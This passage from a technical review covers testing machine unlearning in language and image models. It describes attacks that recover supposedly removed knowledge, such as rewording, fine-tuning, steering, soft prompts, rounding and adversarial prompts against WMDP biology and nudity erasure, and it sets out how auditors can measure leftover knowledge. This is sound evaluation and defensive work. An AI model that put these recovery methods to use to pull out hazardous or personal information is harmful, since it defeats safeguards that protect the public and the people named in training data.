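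In an invented example, a tester must choose among several unlearned models, one of which has a loss of 2 on the fact that an author writes in Urdu. In one case, the retained data mention the author's lectures on Urdu poetry, so a reference model retrained on only those data would infer the fact and also have a loss of 2. In another case, the retained data contain no such hint, and the reference's loss would be 8. If the tester's measurements are the same in both cases, any rule based on them must choose the same model in both, and that choice will be wrong in at least one.

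Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the theorem rests on strong assumptions. It depends heavily on the assumption that no model could be acceptable in both worlds. It also assumes that the damage measurement correctly identifies a good model once the tester knows τ. The theorem is best understood as a precise account of what a tester needs to know.

TOFU is a real example of the problem. Its reference model has a loss of roughly 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten questions, while the loss on new questions never used in training is about 8. The stock phrases that TOFU answers share probably explain part of this gap. A test that requires forgotten facts to look like facts never learned can't work here. It rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, and would presumably have rejected the reference model as well.

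The same test worked well on invented facts that a model couldn't infer. It rejected the model that still knew them in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. Yang and Yeung also found a way to estimate how far a fact can be inferred, without training a reference. They put the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt, measure its loss on the fact, and subtract the loss of the model before unlearning. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the reference and the model before unlearning.

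A model can pass such a test without matching the reference. Yang and Yeung first required every model to meet fixed limits on damage as well, and the reference met all the requirements in only 1 of 45 cases. They then set the limits according to how much references vary between training runs. Of 820 unlearned models, 38 passed, but 29 of these belonged to the family whose references varied most, so its limits were the loosest. With the strictest limit applied to every family, only 4 passed.

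### Whether suppression is enough

Some researchers hold that if knowledge can be recovered, it was never erased. Liu and Zhang take this view of image generators, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* takes the same view of language models. This standard is sensible for models with open weights, since anyone can quantize them, fine-tune them or read their hidden states.

Others put more weight on how people can use the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that suppression can't replace removal where a law requires a developer to remove training data. In other cases suppression may be enough, depending on the law and on whether exposing the information takes unusual, hostile use of the model. A customer of an online service can't feed the model arbitrary vectors or fill in its pruned weights, so a recovery that needs the weights may have little practical importance for that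 service.

Keeping the weights private doesn't stop every attack. Someone using the model through an ordinary service can recover unlearned knowledge by asking in another language, sampling repeatedly or combining prompts. A company may also publish the weights later, or someone may steal them.

European data-protection law takes account of both access and effort. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put it outside the General Data Protection Regulation. The opinion doesn't specifically address unlearning, but the question is similar. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. If someone could obtain the data by means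 reasonably likely to be used, the model isn't anonymous.

Two risks must be insignificant: that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, and that queries produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Regulators should consider the cost and time involved, the available technology, and any extra information a person would need. The last factor presumably excludes a soft prompt fitted to a complete answer, because an attacker who can fit one already has the data.

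The EDPB accepts that a regulator might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. It also wants regulators to consider unintended disclosure of the model. Measures that change only the outputs may reduce the risk from queries but not the risk of direct extraction. When a developer reports that a model withstood well-known attacks, regulators should treat this as evidence only that it resists those attacks.

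This approach resembles the definition based on a list of attacks, but it limits the list to attacks someone might realistically try and doesn't use a retrained reference as its standard. The opinion also notes that people may extract personal data that a model has inferred statistically, whether or not the data are accurate. A model could therefore match its reference exactly and still not count as anonymous, because the reference might also reveal personal data.

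## How to test whether a capability was removed

Developers and outside auditors can use recovery attacks to find out what knowledge an unlearned model retains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that the field has no unified standard for such tests, which makes results hard to compare. But recent recommendations and the mistakes in earlier tests suggest a sensible order of work, with much of the effort going into preparation.

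### Stating the claim

The developer should first write down a claim that a test could contradict. "The model has forgotten these authors" could mean that it doesn't discuss them in ordinary use, that it resists a list of attacks, or that it has no advantage over a retrained reference. Each claim needs a different test.

Removing the influence of training data includes removing the skills that the data taught. In their position paper on the word "unlearning", Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model. If the developer's model refuses to repeat those solutions but keeps the skill it gained from them, their influence remains. The test should therefore use new mathematics problems, and the model should score the same as one trained without the solutions.

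The claim should also state what access people will have to the model, since this determines which attacks matter.

| Access | Attacks to include |
|---|---|
| Questions only | Rewording, other languages, examples in the prompt, repeated sampling, new random seeds |
| Output probabilities | All of the above, and prompt searches guided by the probabilities |
| Weights | All of the above, and rounding, unrelated fine-tuning, steering, soft prompts and relearning |

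Tests should also account for what attackers know. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static attackers, who write their prompts without seeing the model, from adaptive ones, who know its weights and how the developer unlearned the concept. Anyone can study the weights of an open model, so its developer should assume that attackers will be adaptive.

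### Choosing a reference

Retraining a reference model is often too expensive, and every substitute has a weakness. Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute as long as the developer says what it does and doesn't approximate.

| Reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A model retrained from scratch without the forget set | Costs about as much as the original training and needs a complete forget set |
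| The same base model, fine-tuned again without the forget set | Covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning |
| A saved copy from before the model saw the forget set | Lacks everything the model learned afterwards |
| Small models retrained without the forget set | Large models may behave differently |
| A model trained on filtered data | The filter misses some of the target and removes harmless text |
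| Facts invented after training | May be harder to guess than the forgotten facts |

Testing with invented facts doesn't require a second model. The defender writes questions about people or events that don't exist, makes them as similar as possible to the questions about forgotten facts, and runs the attacks on both sets. If an attack produces the invented answers as often as the forgotten ones, the model must be guessing or the attack must be supplying the answers. For relearning attacks, the defender compares how quickly the model learns each set. This method works badly on targets like TOFU, where even the retrained reference model assigns higher probability to the forgotten answers than to invented ones.

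### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with and without text about the biology covered by the WMDP benchmark. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 specialist documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the keywords. This flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a short final stage.

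The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder one did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and removed only about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so filtering adds little computation for a developer who does it before training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the biology questions, they scored around chance when they rated each possible answer separately. The ordinary multiple-choice format is less trustworthy, since always picking the longest option gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed from their multiple-choice tests every question that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

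The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the specialist documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They estimated that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best defences added after training. One such defence, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. One would expect this if circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge and the filtered models had never acquired it.

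One attack altered the filtered models' hidden states, using changes fitted to 32 separate questions. It raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but not their scores when they rated each answer on its own. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. In an unlearned model, the same gain would have looked like recovered knowledge.

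The filtered and unfiltered models have the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens. A researcher can therefore make the unfiltered model unlearn the biology and use a filtered model as the reference. The match isn't perfect, because the strict filter also removed a lot of harmless science. If this made the reference worse at guessing, the test would overstate the residual knowledge in the unlearned model. Any dangerous text that the filter missed would make the test understate it.

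Filtering has clear limits as a safeguard. The filtered models could answer the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by such prompts. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps isn't much for a determined attacker. They think the attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training data, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

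Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filtered harmful content from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the developers' models would make suitable references.

### Checks before any attack

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, recommend checking that a test is valid before using it. They worked with models that answer questions about pictures, and fine-tuned their reference models on the retain set alone.

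One test first checks whether the original model had learned the forget set, by requiring it to beat the reference model by at least 15 percentage points on those questions. On one benchmark of invented people, the original model answered 18.9% correctly and the reference model 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points. With 100 questions, that gap is too narrow to rank unlearning methods, because chance alone could produce differences of a similar size.

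Testers also look for duplicate questions in the benchmark. MMBench, for example, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats questions with the options in a different order. A random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so the model keeps training on what it is supposed to forget.

The scoring also needs a check, and Khan and colleagues use placebo answers, which are deliberately wrong, for this. One lenient scorer accepted any response that contained the correct letter. When the prompt didn't list the options, it gave an untrained model 87% for the correct letters and 84% for the placebo letters. It also cut the measured gap between the original and the reference from 18 points to 4, which would have made it seem that the original had never learned the material.

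Mistakes in the training code can have the same effect. Khan and colleagues reintroduced two bugs, one at a time. Each bug stopped the original model from memorising the forget set, but both training runs finished without an error message.

### Splitting the forget set

The defender should split the forget set into one part for fitting the attacks, one for choosing their settings, and one for the final score. Without a separate part for choosing settings, the score is only an upper bound on how much the attacks recover. For this reason, the 90% of forgotten TOFU facts recovered with steering vectors, the highest figure reported, is an upper bound.

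The data used to retrain the model and the data used to test it must contain different facts, not just different examples of the same fact. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a model forget three celebrities, then retrained it on photographs from the forget set. The labels were the original model's answers, so the retraining linked the faces to the names. If the model then recognises one of these people in a new photograph, it may have learned the name from the retraining. A stricter test would be to retrain the model on two of the celebrities and ask about the third.

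Feng and colleagues use the term "minimal information injection" for the general principle that a test should add as little information as possible through its prompts or its changes to the weights. They also recommend testing open-ended answers, because a model may behave differently when it has no options to choose from.

Some targets, such as churches, can't be split into separate facts, so a test for them depends entirely on the reference.

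### Running the attacks

The defender should start with the attacks that need the least access. If rewording a question is enough to disprove the claim of removal, the defender can stop there. Otherwise, the first attack that succeeds shows which users could recover the target. Each attack needs the same budget on the unlearned model, the reference and the original, including the number of prompts, samples, training steps and settings tried.

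Running the same test on the original model shows how much there was to recover. In a comparison by Mansi and colleagues, a standard set of prompts led an ESD-erased version of Stable Diffusion to produce nudity in 14.0% of images, compared with only 17.9% for the original model. With prompts optimised to bring out the concept, the rates were 76.1% for the erased model and 79.7% for the original.

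The reference shows how much of a recovery can happen without residual knowledge. Khan and colleagues took the forgotten questions that a model got wrong and asked them again with the answer options in other orders. In one setting, the unlearned models answered 13% of these questions correctly in every new order. This could have been mistaken for hidden knowledge without the reference, which scored 26% on the same measure.

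They then trained another original model on each question with the answer options in several orders, so it had to learn the answer's content instead of its position. On science questions, its unlearned versions recovered 25% and the reference only 6%, which does suggest residual knowledge. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%. This part of the study used only one backbone and one random seed.

Unlearning, attacking and training a reference model all involve chance, so the defender should repeat each with several random seeds. The tests should also use the numerical precision at which people will run the model, since rounding can undo some unlearning. Activation fragmentation might help a defender decide what to test first, but it can't replace the attacks.

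For relearning and optimised prompts, recovery should be plotted against effort. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 60% after 20 training steps and the reference needs 200, but both end at 80%. Comparing only the final scores would miss the difference in relearning speed. A very short test could also miss a difference if the suppression takes some training to break.

The defender should also report the worst case. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, the researchers define this as

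R = max A(attack)

where A is an attack's success rate and the maximum is over all the attacks tried. That suits a claim that the target will not appear. A claim of erasure needs the largest excess over the reference instead, because a soft prompt fitted to complete answers could score 100% on both models. When there are many attacks, the highest score is also likely to be partly luck. The defender can correct for this by choosing the worst attack on the questions used for settings, then measuring it again on the held-out ones.

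### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. After an attack, a defender asks three models the same 200 held-out questions. The unlearned model answers 46% correctly, the reference 30% and the original 70%. The unlearned model's excess over the reference is 16 points, with a standard error of

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The 95% interval is 16 ± 1.96 × 4.8, or about 7 to 25 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole excess. The original model leads the reference by 40 points, and the unlearned model still shows 16/40, or 40%, of that lead. This percentage is quite uncertain, with an interval of about 19% to 61%, because all three scores contain some error.

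The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which may not be true. Suppose the 200 questions cover ten authors, with 20 questions each, and the results for questions about the same author have a correlation of 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the interval widens to about 0 to 32 points. Asking a few questions about each of many authors is therefore better. Comparing the models question by question can also narrow the interval, since they tend to answer the same questions correctly.

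The interval also leaves out random variation between training runs. If retraining the reference model typically changes its score by 4 points, the standard error rises from 4.8 to √(4.8² + 4²) ≈ 6.2 points, and the original interval of 7 to 25 becomes about 4 to 28. Training several reference models reduces this part of the error.

Now suppose that another attack fails in all 300 trials. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

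(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 1%. The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of about 1%. If people made a million such attempts on a public service, 10,000 of them could succeed. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

### Common errors

Most of the usual mistakes leave visible signs, provided the defender has run the attack on all three models and kept the outputs.

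| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Fitting the attack to the test answers | Models that never learned the facts produce them too, and success drops on held-out facts |
| Counting any success over many tries | Scores climb with the number of tries on every model, including the reference |
| Using a weak attack | It fails even on a model that merely refuses to answer, or its success is still rising when the budget runs out |
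| Trusting a detector that misreads images | People who look at the images disagree with it |
| Mistaking general damage for forgetting | Scores on retained subjects fall as well, or the answers are gibberish |

A defender can check for weak attacks by training a copy of the original model to refuse questions about the target, then running each attack on that copy. The copy almost certainly still has the knowledge, so if an attack recovers nothing from it, the same attack's failure on the unlearned model is little evidence that the knowledge was removed.

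When an attack optimises its inputs, a high success rate may only mean that the attack fooled the detector. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* points this out and therefore also requires the image to match the prompt, as measured by CLIP. But CLIP also makes errors, so somebody should still look at a sample of the images.

Automatic scores that only measure a text's overlap with the correct answer can overstate how well unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that repeated the word "always" after gradient ascent, which such a score counts as successful forgetting. The score can also count a paraphrase as forgetting, even if the paraphrase reveals the same sensitive information.

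Khan and colleagues measured how much general damage to a model can distort a comparison. They made 234 unlearned models with six methods at three learning rates, and 64 of these fell below 70% accuracy on the retain set. The reference models answered between 77% and 82% of the forget questions in these settings, because much of the material was easy to infer, so a model that answers hardly any of them has forgotten too much. For one set of models, training on random wrong answers gave the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate, but at the highest rate its scores were also the furthest from the reference's.

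They also compared each unlearned model with the original, which shows the result of doing nothing. Of the 170 models that weren't badly damaged, 132 had scores closer to the reference's than the original did, but 159 had hidden states further from the reference's than the original's were. A model can therefore come closer to the reference's accuracy while becoming less like it internally. The larger distance doesn't prove that knowledge remains, since any edit can change the hidden states.

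### What existing test suites omit

TOFU includes a retrained reference model, but Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers use its questions without the reference and treat wrong answers as success. MUSE also has a retrained model and compares other models with it when testing for privacy leaks, but its memorisation tests treat less overlap with the correct text as better. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, has a wide range of adversarial prompts but no retrained reference. WMDP measures whether a capability has declined but doesn't define which training data the developer should have removed.

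Tests with fixed questions can also overstate how well unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) found that small changes to popular benchmarks, not designed as attacks, could produce results that contradicted reports of successful unlearning. GEMMU, a more recent study cited by Khan and colleagues, similarly criticizes tests that reuse the questions used for unlearning. It also found that the best method changed with the learning rate, so comparing all methods at one learning rate can be misleading.

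For image generators, the EraseBench suite in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) measures damage to concepts the developer wanted to keep. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) test whether the erased concept returns through prompts, learned words or starting noise. They erased ten everyday objects, including cats, ships and lorries, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to count how often the objects reappeared. One of their three erasure methods, Receler, trains the model against adversarial prompts.

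| Input | Original model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| New word learned with the unlearned model | – | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| New word learned with the original model | – | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise computed with the unlearned model, empty prompt | – | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
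| Noise computed with the original model, empty prompt | – | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Weng and colleagues computed the starting noise from pictures of the target, so it is the weakest evidence of residual knowledge in the table, even though they consider it the most severe vulnerability. The adversarial prompts are more informative because they contain no picture. The main results include no generator trained without the concepts, and the suite doesn't test rounding or fine-tuning.

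Weng and colleagues also propose a defence that finds the part of the image linked to the target's name and replaces it with random noise during generation. With noise computed from the unlearned model, the defence reduced the ESD rate from 92.9% to 35.1%. It could help a company that runs the generator on its own servers, but anyone with the weights can skip this step.

Mansi and colleagues ran a limited test of changes to the weights. Their method repeatedly identifies the cross-attention weights that contribute most to a concept and changes only those. After removing nudity, they ran the model in a 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats. The format made little difference: a strong prompt attack on one version succeeded between 3.9% and 4.9% of the time. But the same attack had succeeded only 1.2% of the time in their main comparison, a larger difference than any between the formats. They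 did not test 8-bit or 4-bit formats, where rounding changes the weights much more.

They also fine-tuned the unlearned model on 349 nude images for 30 steps, which raised the share of images that a detector flagged from 0.27% to 0.38%. They call the recovery negligible, which it was after 30 steps. But that is a very short run compared with about 200 steps for reverse-guided fine-tuning and 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. They don't report the same attack on a model unlearned in another way, so 30 steps may be too few to restore nudity to any model. A longer run with several checkpoints, repeated on other unlearned models and on a generator trained without nudity, would show how much of the resistance comes from their method.
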